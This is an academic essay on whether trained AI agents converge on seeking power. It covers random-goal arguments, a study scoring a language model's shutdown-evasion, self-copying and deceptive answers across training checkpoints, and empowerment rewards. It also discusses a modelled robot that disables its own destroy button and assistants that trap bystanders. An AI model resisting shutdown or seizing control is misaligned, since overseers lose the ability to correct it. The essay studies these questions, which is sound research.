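In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets aside both objections by considering a perfectly rational agent with random goals, and he still finds much less convergence on power than Bostrom did. He grants that an agent trained for a task would, fairly plausibly, be more likely to want to do that task, but he doesn't pursue this worry.

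Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function $D$ that assigns a number to each outcome, meaning each complete way the world might turn out. The desires are "random" if every outcome has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and learning one outcome's number reveals nothing about the rest. He proves that in any one-off decision, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer action $a$ to action $b$ as the reverse. The four-state example fits this result, since moving to B and shutting down are each optimal in 6 permutations.

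Differences appear once there are at least three actions. Let $P_a(W)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $W$. If the numbers $D(W)$ follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of $a$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_a(W)^2}.$$

An action's value has a spread of $\sigma$ if its outcome is certain, and $\sigma/2$ if it leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. All actions have the same value on average, but one with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. So an agent with random goals is more likely to choose actions whose outcomes are more certain. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

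A bias toward choices that leave less to chance doesn't reliably favour survival. Gallow remarks that if an agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending it.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving current desires and one towards actions that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the first in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The second is close to what the 2021 theorems describe. Gallow warns that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival, resources or power in the everyday sense, though they may overlap in a given decision.

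Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. His agents also maximise expected utility and have random goals, but he assumes less about the randomness. Every permutation of a utility function must be equally likely, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. He measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one action than another if the first leaves open every lottery the second does, and more.

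Tarsney argues that survival fits this pattern with a little idealisation, because a living agent could do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened if it had died. Suppose the four states of the example are final outcomes, and the agent can either shut down now or keep all four open. If a live state is best, which has probability 3/4, the agent stays on. If the off state is best, the agent loses nothing by waiting, and Tarsney's agents choose at random between equally good options. The agent therefore stays on with probability $\frac34+\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac78$.

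Gallow and Tarsney can both be right, because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow thinks that for real decisions, the description of an outcome should include what the agent did. A world where the agent lived and did nothing is then a different outcome from one where it shut down, and the agent may care about the difference. On that description, staying alive never includes the option of shutting down now, so this argument for survival doesn't apply. Whether real agents care about such differences depends on their goals, which brings back the problem that assuming random goals was supposed to avoid.

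Tarsney also proves a limit on his own thesis. Any notion of power that predicts the choices of random agents must leave some pairs of options unranked. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four, the agent chooses between two kinds of control:

- It can rule out one outcome, after which the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
- It can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

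Suppose an agent is content with any outcome except one, with utilities 1, 1, 1 and 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making a good one more likely gives it 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome, with utilities 1, 0, 0 and 0, gets 1/3 from ruling out an unwanted outcome and 1/2 from making its favourite more likely. Which option is more powerful depends on how easy the agent is to please, and we can't settle that if we don't know its goals.

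The problem disappears as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for that and where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. He also says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything close to random.

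This is a real defence of the thesis, but it does not answer the objection about trained agents, because both philosophers assume a perfectly rational agent and stipulate its goals.

### A language model trained on mathematics and code

Even if designers specify a reward function perfectly, the agent may not pursue it. Turner has summed up this remaining part of the objection in the slogan "reward is not the optimization target".

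Researchers can still observe how training changes behaviour without settling what the agent wants. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training that never rewarded power. The model's developers have released copies saved at many points in training. The developers first trained it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour preferred responses over rejected ones (direct preference optimisation), and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests.

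The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is in charge of a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to say how it would handle them, including any steps that people might not notice at once. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored 0.5 or above counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the same responses as a check.

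| Point in training | Instrumental responses (of 76) | Rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. Most of the rise came during preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 could easily be noise, because it was a net increase of only six responses since the start of reinforcement learning, and the neighbouring checkpoints at steps 175 and 275 were no higher than at that start.

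The later fall is larger and steadier. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, instrumental responses disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this comparison, but all are between 0.009 and 0.03.

The rise and fall rest on GPT-4o's judgement alone, because the second judge, Gemini, seems to have found hardly any instrumental behaviour at any stage. In every row of the table, the share of responses GPT-4o flagged and the agreement between the judges add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the judges disagreed only on the flagged responses. The average difference between the two judges' scores is also nearly identical to GPT-4o's average score, as it would be if Gemini's scores were close to zero. Alparslan and colleagues describe the average agreement of 68.75% as moderate, and suggest that agreement is highest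 for the final model because its responses are easier to classify. But if Gemini flagged almost nothing, agreement would be highest there simply because GPT-4o flagged the fewest responses.

The 1,024-token cap on responses (roughly 700 to 800 words) could also have affected the results. A model trained to reason at length may not finish within the cap, and if reinforcement learning changed how long the model reasons, the judge would have read different portions of its responses at different stages of training. The researchers did check whether harsh wording in the prompts explained the trend, and found that it did not.

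They also tested a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at only two points. Its rate fell from 35.53% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.37% at the end of reinforcement learning. This supports the decline seen in the smaller model, but the larger model's rate was higher at both points. If that difference is real, more capable models in this family show more of the behaviour, as defenders of instrumental convergence would expect. Alparslan and colleagues also cite earlier studies that identify conditions under which systems trained by reinforcement learning show deception or reward-seeking, so a decline in one model family doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally reduces the behaviour.

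Even a perfectly measured decline in power-seeking would not refute the theorems. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same reward whether or not the model has resources, copies of itself or a way to avoid shutdown. Power is of almost no use in such training, so the convergence argument gives little reason to expect the model to learn to seek it. The result counts against the cruder belief that optimising a model hard against any reward will make it more inclined to seek power. The benchmark scores written responses to imagined situations, so a lower score could mean that the model had become less inclined to seek power or only less inclined to write about doing so.

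### What an answer would have to show

Answering the claim about optimality requires evidence that trained agents themselves gain and keep control over their futures, and do so more than comparable agents trained on something else. This evidence should include choices that rarely come up in training, especially shutdown. A theorem about suboptimal agents would also help if real training meets its assumptions.

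One way to answer the claim about goals is with a defensible estimate of how likely training is to produce each kind of goal, but nobody has one. The other is to argue from a particular, known reward function, which requires no such estimate.

To address the claim that agents may not pursue their reward, researchers must observe a trained agent when the reward and what usually accompanies it no longer occur together, as when the exits from A disappear.

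## The argument that an empowerment reward answers the objection

Empowerment is the most direct reward function to argue from, because it rewards an agent for having control over the future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to measure that kind of preparedness without first specifying the agent's goal.

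### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is defined using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A channel is anything that connects an input to an output, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it. To calculate empowerment, we treat the world as the channel, with the agent's actions as the input and a later state as the output. For example, an agent could send a message to someone who sees only where it ends up. If it can choose between two places, it can send one bit, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and with four places it can send two bits.

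Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. The mutual information between an action $A$ and the next state $S'$ is the amount of uncertainty about $S'$ that disappears once we learn $A$. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce from state $s$:

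$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s) = \max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

In a deterministic world, the action determines the next state, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the four-state example, a live state has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment and the off state has $\log_2 1 = 0$. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, and write that maximising empowerment "provides a natural drive for death aversion".

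Noise lowers empowerment even when it removes no options. Suppose that half the time the agent moves to one of the four states at random, whatever it chose. From A, it then reaches the state it chose with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. It can still reach all four, but its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45.

We can also look further ahead by taking a sequence of $n$ actions as the input and the state after the last one as the output. The number of sequences grows quickly with $n$, and an agent with five actions has almost ten million sequences of ten steps. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) therefore introduces a way to estimate empowerment from a sparse sample of sequences.

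*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) shows another drawback of long horizons in a small gridworld. Within 32 steps, the agent can get from almost any square to almost any other, so empowerment is nearly the same everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer one square to another. The paper instead adds up the empowerment at every horizon, giving longer horizons less weight. In the four-state example, the horizon makes no difference because a live state has 2 bits of empowerment and the off state has 0 at every horizon.

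### Being in control and exerting it

Potential empowerment, the measure defined so far, doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Effective empowerment measures the control that a particular set of behaviours exerts. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has many trails to choose from, but only uses that choice by setting off down one of them.

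To calculate effective empowerment, we start with a set of skills, which are policies such as "go to B and stay there". We pick a skill at random, run it, and look at the agent's state at a random later moment. The effective empowerment of the set is the mutual information between the skill we picked and the state we found. From A, four skills that head for four different states score 2 bits. If two of them head for A and two for B, the set scores 1 bit, and if all four stay at A, it scores 0 bits. A's potential empowerment is 2 bits in all three cases, because that is the highest score any set of skills could get from A.

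Rewards based on the two quantities favour different behaviour. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment can stay at A forever and collect 2 bits at every step. An agent that tried to exert 2 bits with every action would have to choose all four states equally often, so it would be permanently off after four steps on average. It would do better to move at random among A, B and C, which exerts $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per step indefinitely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes how an agent rewarded for the control it exerts could stay in a relatively small area and keep switching between the many states within reach.

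An empowerment reward, in the sense that matters here, pays for potential empowerment.

### Four premises

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn in their ethics statement that training an assistant to empower itself "would create a general power-seeking agent". They don't spell out why. A full argument needs four premises:

1. The designers know the reward function, so nobody has to assume a distribution over goals.
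2. States with high empowerment give the agent power.
3. Training produces an agent that does well on this reward.
4. The agent goes on seeking empowerment outside training.

If all four premises are true, the trained agent seeks power, and the argument has answered each part of the critics' objection. Critics say that an agent's goals are not random, but given premise 1, they don't have to be. Critics also say that trained agents aren't optimal, but premise 3 requires only a good agent. Their last point, that an agent may not pursue its reward, is false if premise 4 is true. Premise 2 doesn't answer any part of the objection, but the argument needs it because the reward is measured in bits, and it isn't obvious that an agent with many bits is powerful in any sense we should worry about.

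Premise 1 looks like the safest of the four, since it is about code that the designers wrote themselves.

### How much a known reward settles

Under premise 1, the reward makes shutdown strictly worse than staying on in the four-state example. An agent that starts at A and never shuts down has a return of $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$, while one that shuts down at its first move gets only the 2 bits for its starting state. Thorstad's question about how easily the agent could have had different goals also doesn't arise, because the designers gave it this reward on purpose.

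A known reward even helps with Thorstad's Dreamland, where four connected off states made shutting down optimal for most permutations. Under an empowerment reward, staying on can still be better. If a live state can reach all seven states in one step, it has $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits of empowerment, while an off state has 2 because it can reach only the four off states. The live state still has more empowerment if more off states are added, as long as it can reach all of them directly.

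But suppose Dreamland has five off states, and the agent can enter it only through one of them. A live state can then reach four states in one step and has 2 bits of empowerment. An off state can reach five and has 2.32 bits, so an agent rewarded for one-step empowerment should shut down. If the reward measures empowerment over two steps instead, a live state can reach all eight states and has 3 bits, so the agent should stay on. Even when the reward function is known, the designers' choices about how to describe the world still matter, because they are now part of the reward function and include how far ahead to look.

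Researchers who use an empowerment reward also have to decide which changes in the world count. In the Crafter experiments in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues counted only changes in the agent's inventory. If they had also counted health, hunger and thirst, the agent could have earned reward by controlling them precisely, for instance with a skill that lowers its own health. The restriction is sensible, but it means the researchers decided in advance to reward control over wood and tools and not control over hunger.

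Outside toy worlds, nobody can compute the reward exactly either, so Ji and colleagues estimate it by training two policies at once. The first learns a set of skills, and a classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from the states it reached. A starting state scores high if the classifier can easily tell apart the skills used from it. The second policy trains on these scores as its reward. In theory, the score is a lower bound on the true potential empowerment, because the agent may not have found the best skills for a state yet. For example, a workshop full of tools would score poorly until the agent had learned to use them.

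So the reward for a given state changes during training as the skills improve. The formula is known, but nobody can tell in advance what reward it will give each state, and Crafter has no equivalent of the four-state calculation, where we simply compared two returns. Premise 1 is still true in the sense the argument needs. The argument doesn't rely on any claim about what fraction of possible goals favour power, which was the step the critics found least convincing.

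### The charge of changing the question

The argument avoids the counting step, but it no longer addresses unintended power-seeking. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about what arbitrary goals lead to. They were alarming because they suggested that designers who wanted a chess player or a cleaning robot might get an agent that held on to power, although nobody had asked for one. The argument from empowerment starts with designers who did ask for such an agent, so it can't show whether most goals lead to power-seeking.

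This charge is correct. Even if all four premises are true, they apply only to agents with one particular reward, so they don't establish whether agents trained on ordinary tasks seek power. Thorstad could accept the whole argument and reply that designers should choose a different reward.

The natural reply to the objection is that people already use empowerment rewards. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes a way to estimate the highest attainable empowerment from existing recordings alone. A new agent can then use this estimate to decide where to explore.

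The most relevant case is work by Schneider and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Freiburg, who first train a policy with each state's empowerment as its only reward and then continue training it on a task. Someone who looked only at the second stage would see an ordinary task reward and might not realise that the policy was first trained to seek options. If this became a standard way to prepare agents, the argument would apply to many agents whose final reward has nothing to do with control, provided that the early training still affected their behaviour.

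Developers could have a good reason to adopt an empowerment reward. Salge and colleagues describe an AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment gives an agent a general motivation that is useful for a range of later goals. But they note that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that isn't itself highly empowered. A robot that has to squeeze into a dead end to fix a pipe, for example, needs some other reward to get it there. For most jobs, then, designers would still need a reward for the task, with empowerment as a first stage or a supplement.

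The list of relevant uses is also shorter than it looks, because much of the literature on empowerment is about effective rather than potential empowerment. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts empowerment-based methods into four groups, one of which is for discovering diverse skills. Those methods teach an agent to do many distinguishable things from wherever it starts, rather than to move to places where it would have more options, which is the behaviour that resembles power-seeking. Outside toy environments like Schneider and colleagues' gridworld, training on potential empowerment has only just begun. The reply therefore shows that the argument applies to some existing training methods, though only a few at present.

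The argument has a second use that doesn't depend on how common the reward is. Training on empowerment is the most favourable case for the view that trained agents seek power. If agents failed to gain and keep control even when that was all they were rewarded for, it would be hard to believe that they reliably do so as a by-product of learning chess. Success would be much weaker evidence for that view, because an ordinary task reward doesn't reward control directly.

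### Rewarding someone else's control

The argument has the same form if we reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it works for instead of its own. We know this reward function too. If high empowerment gives a person power, training succeeds, and the assistant keeps pursuing the reward after training, then we have built an agent that reliably gives people more control over their lives. Anyone who thinks this conclusion follows too easily has to identify which premise fails, and then check whether it also fails when an agent is rewarded for its own empowerment.

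Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. They reason that people exert little influence when they type boilerplate, because anyone could have predicted it. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To build training examples, they cut each program at a random point and used a language model to find the longest stretch of the following text that was still predictable enough. The assistant then learned to suggest that stretch.

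In tests where another language model took the programmer's place, the resulting assistants raised the success rate on competitive programming problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned baseline. In a double-blind study, 18 people compared one of these assistants with an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens, and 14 preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the untrained model made about 333, of which they accepted 6.2%.

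These results are encouraging for an assistant, but they hardly test the symmetrical argument, because the training contained no reward for empowerment. The assistant imitated selected text, and predictability served as a proxy for low empowerment, an approximation that Ellis and colleagues call rough. Programmers may just like short suggestions from an assistant that stops when it is unsure, which would explain the results equally well.

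In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) did use empowerment as a reward. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes, and rewarded the assistant for the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead. For comparison, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. They tested four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each, checking whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

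| What the assistant can do | Bystander lost control: user's empowerment rewarded | Bystander lost control: user's goal inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed that square and freeing the bystander earned no reward. The definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, so the percentages measure how often drops occurred, not how large they were.

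The last row of the table is a reason not to assume that more capable agents always do more damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants rewarded for empowerment rarely gained from freezing anyone because they already estimated the user's future as if the bystander moved at random. This assumption, which nobody chose for safety reasons, may have made a large difference.

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment would put everyone in the bystander's position. Thorstad objected that keeping options open need not mean disempowering people, and these experiments partly support him, since the bystander lost nothing in 44% to 73% of layouts. But the experiments also show how people can lose control to an agent that isn't trying to harm them. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original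 reward had reduced it, with no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

Even with no bystander, rewarding a person's empowerment can go wrong. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example in which a robot chooses which of two sets of controls a human can use. The first is a board of seven switches, and the human can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which allows $8^3 = 512$ different histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the human go to one of four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. The human wants one of the four goals and doesn't care about the switches, but a robot that maximises human empowerment will turn on the switches and block the goals.

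The second premise is at fault, and the same problem applies to an agent's own empowerment, since an agent can also collect useless switches for itself. When empowerment doesn't bring useful power, human empowerment becomes a worse objective, because an assistant that gives people switches instead of what they want has failed at its job and may do harm. But an agent rewarded for its own empowerment may be less dangerous than the argument predicts, because hoarding useless switches doesn't make it powerful.

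One response is to reward a measure that mentions goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham list many goals that a person might have and estimate the person's chance $C_g$ of reaching each goal $g$. They then define the person's power as

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$, which they set to 2, favours reliable chances over uncertain ones. Someone who can choose among $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, just as with empowerment in a deterministic world, but a switch that serves no goal adds nothing. They tested the measure in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal, which the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

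The later paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also by Heitzig and Potham, works out what such a robot would do in several small models. The robot limits the options it offers people because they make mistakes when they have too many to choose from, whereas a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts, which an ordinary empowerment maximiser would have no reason to do.

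The same paper predicts some less welcome behaviour. For most settings of the model, a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons leaves the pause button working, unless the human is too likely to use the buttons or depends too heavily on the robot's help. But it disables the destroy button, because a human who destroyed it would lose that help for good. Heitzig and Potham also expect that a robot doing research for people might gain more power than they do, if some of its findings were understandable only to the robot.

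This robot gets no reward for its own power. It protects itself because its existence is useful to someone else, the same reason the chess robot has for staying on. So an agent that isn't rewarded for control over its own future may still resist being switched off. But this prediction is about a robot that plans with an accurate model of a very small world. Critics can fairly ask, as they did about the 2021 theorems, whether a trained agent would do the same.

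## Whether high empowerment means the ability to achieve many goals

An agent with many bits of empowerment is powerful only if those bits help it get what it might want, and the board of useless switches shows that they may not. A defender of premise 2 can reply that this case is contrived and that a state with more empowerment usually lets an agent achieve more goals. We can test this reply by comparing empowerment with POWER, which measures the ability to achieve goals directly, as the average best return over many reward functions.

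### Counting states and counting paths

Turner and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix to the 2021 paper and find two faults with empowerment. Both concern the original definition, which is based on where the agent will be in exactly $n$ steps.

Someone has to choose $n$, and there may be no natural choice. Suppose an agent in a hall must step into one of two side rooms and then step back into the hall. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit when $n$ is odd, because it could end up in either room, and 0 when $n$ is even, because it always ends up back in the hall. Empowerment therefore never approaches a limit as $n$ grows. By contrast, with uniform rewards, the hall's POWER approaches 7/12 as the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1.

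The other fault is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can be at the end of the horizon, not on the route it takes. Suppose an agent passes through a red or a black anteroom and then enters a red or a black final room, where it stays. In a strict building, the final room must be the same color as the anteroom. In a free building, the agent can choose again. From either entrance, the agent has two possible locations after any given number of steps, so both entrances have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But if the black anteroom and the red final room each carry a reward of 1, only an agent in the free building can collect both. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, the entrance to the strict building has a POWER of about 0.62, against 0.67 for the free one. The difference shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent visits the anteroom only once.

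Later definitions each fix one of the two faults. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues observe the agent at a random later moment, and the discount rate determines how far ahead that moment tends to be. This gives the hall a stable value, which approaches half a bit for a very patient agent. But it doesn't distinguish between the two buildings, whose entrances both score $\gamma$ bits because one observation reveals at most one of the agent's two choices.

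To distinguish the two buildings, we have to treat the agent's whole path as the output of the channel. Turner and colleagues suggest this change themselves, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) mentions it as a possible generalisation, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt it. The agent's empowerment is then 1 bit in the strict building, which has two possible paths, and 2 bits in the free building, which has four.

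Most paths raise an agent's empowerment score without adding to what it could achieve. From a live state in the four-state example, an agent can follow 88,573 different ten-step paths, which amounts to 16.4 bits. Whatever the rewards of the four states are, the agent can't do better than go straight to the best state and stay there, so only four of those paths can ever be the single best. Each further step adds about 1.6 bits to the score.

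### The size of the set of reachable futures

Ji and colleagues' main result shows what their version of empowerment measures. Starting from state $s$, each policy gives a probability distribution over the agent's state at the random later moment. The set of these distributions for all policies, $\mathcal{P}(s)$, represents the futures the agent can bring about from $s$. In a finite world, this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For the off state, it is a single point. For a live state and a very patient agent, it is close to a tetrahedron, with one corner for each of the four states where the agent could settle.

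To measure distances in this set, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is large if the outcomes typical of $p$ would surprise someone who expected $q$. Their Theorem 4.1 then states that

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The empowerment of $s$ is the radius of the set of reachable futures, which is the distance from a central distribution $q$ to the farthest reachable future. We choose $q$ to make this distance as small as possible. In the tetrahedron, $q$ is the centre, which gives each state a probability of 1/4, and each corner is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits away. The skills that achieve the maximum all lead to corners at this distance.

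POWER depends on the same set, because every reward function has an optimum at some corner of it. Averaging the best returns over reward functions amounts to measuring how far the set extends in many directions. So empowerment and POWER both measure the size of the set, empowerment by its radius and POWER by something like its average width.

The same states offer no control on both measures. If empowerment in this sense is zero, every policy leads to the same future, so the agent's choices can't improve its return under any reward function. If it is above zero, the agent can reach at least two different futures, and one gives a higher return than the other under some reward functions. An agent that enters a single permanent off state therefore loses all control on either measure. Premise 2 is most secure when comparing staying on with shutting down.

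Ji and colleagues also give an example in which empowerment looks like resource acquisition. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5×5 grid with walls. A key at the top opens areas that the agent otherwise can't enter. The policy that maximises empowerment fetches the key and carries it to the middle of the room. The same square has less empowerment without the key, so the agent isn't just heading for the middle of the map. The key is also useful for many goals, because the agent can't reach a reward in the locked areas without it.

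Which state counts as central still depends on how far ahead we look. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with a narrow opening, the middle of each half can have the most empowerment at $\gamma = 0.5$, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ the opening has the most, because an agent there can quickly reach either side. Designers therefore have to choose a horizon by setting the discount rate.

### What a high score guarantees

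For a single choice, a short argument leads from bits to goals. Let $C_g$ be the highest probability with which any available action produces outcome $g$. Heitzig and Potham prove that

$$\mathcal{E} \le \log_2 \sum_g C_g.$$

Mutual information depends on how much more likely each outcome becomes once we know the action, and $C_g$ is the highest probability that any action can give outcome $g$. If an agent has 2 bits of empowerment, its values of $C_g$ must therefore add up to at least 4. If its goal is picked at random from ten possible outcomes, it can achieve that goal with a probability of at least 40%.

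Ji and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 gives a similar guarantee for agents that act over many steps. Suppose an agent has learned a set of skills without any task. It then receives a reward function and picks the skill with the highest return. Each state's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest version, a variance equal to the number of states. Let $J(s)$ be the average reward per step, suitably discounted, that the agent gets from its best skill. The theorem states that

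$$J(s) \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c = \sup_{x\ge 0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}}\approx 0.80,$$

where $Z$ is the skill and $S_+$ the state at the random later moment. With the best possible skills, the mutual information on the right is the state's empowerment. The formula measures it in nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits, so each bit guarantees an average return of at least 0.34.

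The proof first gives a lower bound on $J$ in terms of how spread out the skills' futures are. An agent that can pick its skill does at least as well as one that chooses only between a particular skill and a random one, and how much it gains from that choice depends on how far apart the two futures are. The proof then shows that skills can't convey much information unless their futures are spread out.

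In the four-state example, a very patient agent in a live state has 2 bits of empowerment, which guarantees a return of at least about 0.69. The agent's actual return is 2.06, about three times that. Ji and colleagues found that the bound gets tighter as the agent's control over its destination improves, and looser as the number of possible destinations grows.

The theorem is directly relevant to premise 2 because $J$ is nearly the same as POWER. If the skills include an optimal policy for every reward function, $J$ equals $\gamma$ times the POWER of the state for these rewards. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, but the formula also works here. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least some POWER.

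The argument from empowerment was supposed to avoid random goals, but the theorem still averages over rewards that treat every state alike. This average measures what an agent could do from a given position and doesn't predict which goal the agent has, so Thorstad's complaint that nobody picks an agent's goals at random is much less damaging here. The important question is instead whether the average covers the kinds of goal we care about.

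### Why the guarantee does not rank states

A lower bound of this kind isn't enough to determine which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From one, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From the other, it can aim for any of three outcomes but reaches its target with probability only 23/30, and otherwise ends up at one of the other two with equal probability. The two-outcome state has more empowerment, but the three-outcome state has a higher $J$.

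The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the variance of the rewards equals the number of outcomes, which is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. More widely spread rewards raise the best return by themselves. Ji and colleagues scale the variance this way so that splitting a state into two halves that every skill visits equally often doesn't change the distribution of returns. But an agent deciding which of the two starting states to go to would face one reward distribution, not a different one for each state.

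The last column of the table shows that comparison, with each outcome's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The bottom row shows the same example with the hit rate raised to 80%.

| What the agent can reach | Empowerment (bits) | $J$ with variance 2 or 3 | POWER with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, always hits | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| Three outcomes, hits 23/30 of the time | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.663 |
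| Three outcomes, hits 80% of the time | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.675 |

With a shared reward distribution, the two-outcome state has slightly more POWER in Ji and colleagues' example, so POWER and empowerment agree. The two measures disagree at a hit rate of 80%, so Ji and colleagues' general point still holds. The three-outcome state has more POWER once the hit rate exceeds 7/9, or about 78%, but it doesn't have more empowerment until the hit rate reaches about 90%. Between those rates, an agent that follows empowerment goes to the state that is worse for the average goal, though the difference in this example is small, at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

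Which state is more powerful also depends on how much we value reliability, so even measures defined explicitly in terms of goals can rank the two states differently. At an 80% hit rate, the values of $C_g$ add up to 2.4 for the three-outcome state and 2 for the other. Heitzig and Potham's measure squares the values before adding them, which gives 1.92 and 2 and reverses the order.

A simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues indicates how often such disagreements arise in worlds that weren't designed to produce them. They generated 1,000 worlds with 50 states each. In every state, an agent had eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a score that ranks states by the sum of their $C_g$ values, and so by how attainable the goals are. The average rank correlation (Kendall's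 $\tau$) was 0.58, which means that the two scores put two randomly chosen states from the same world in the same order about 79% of the time.

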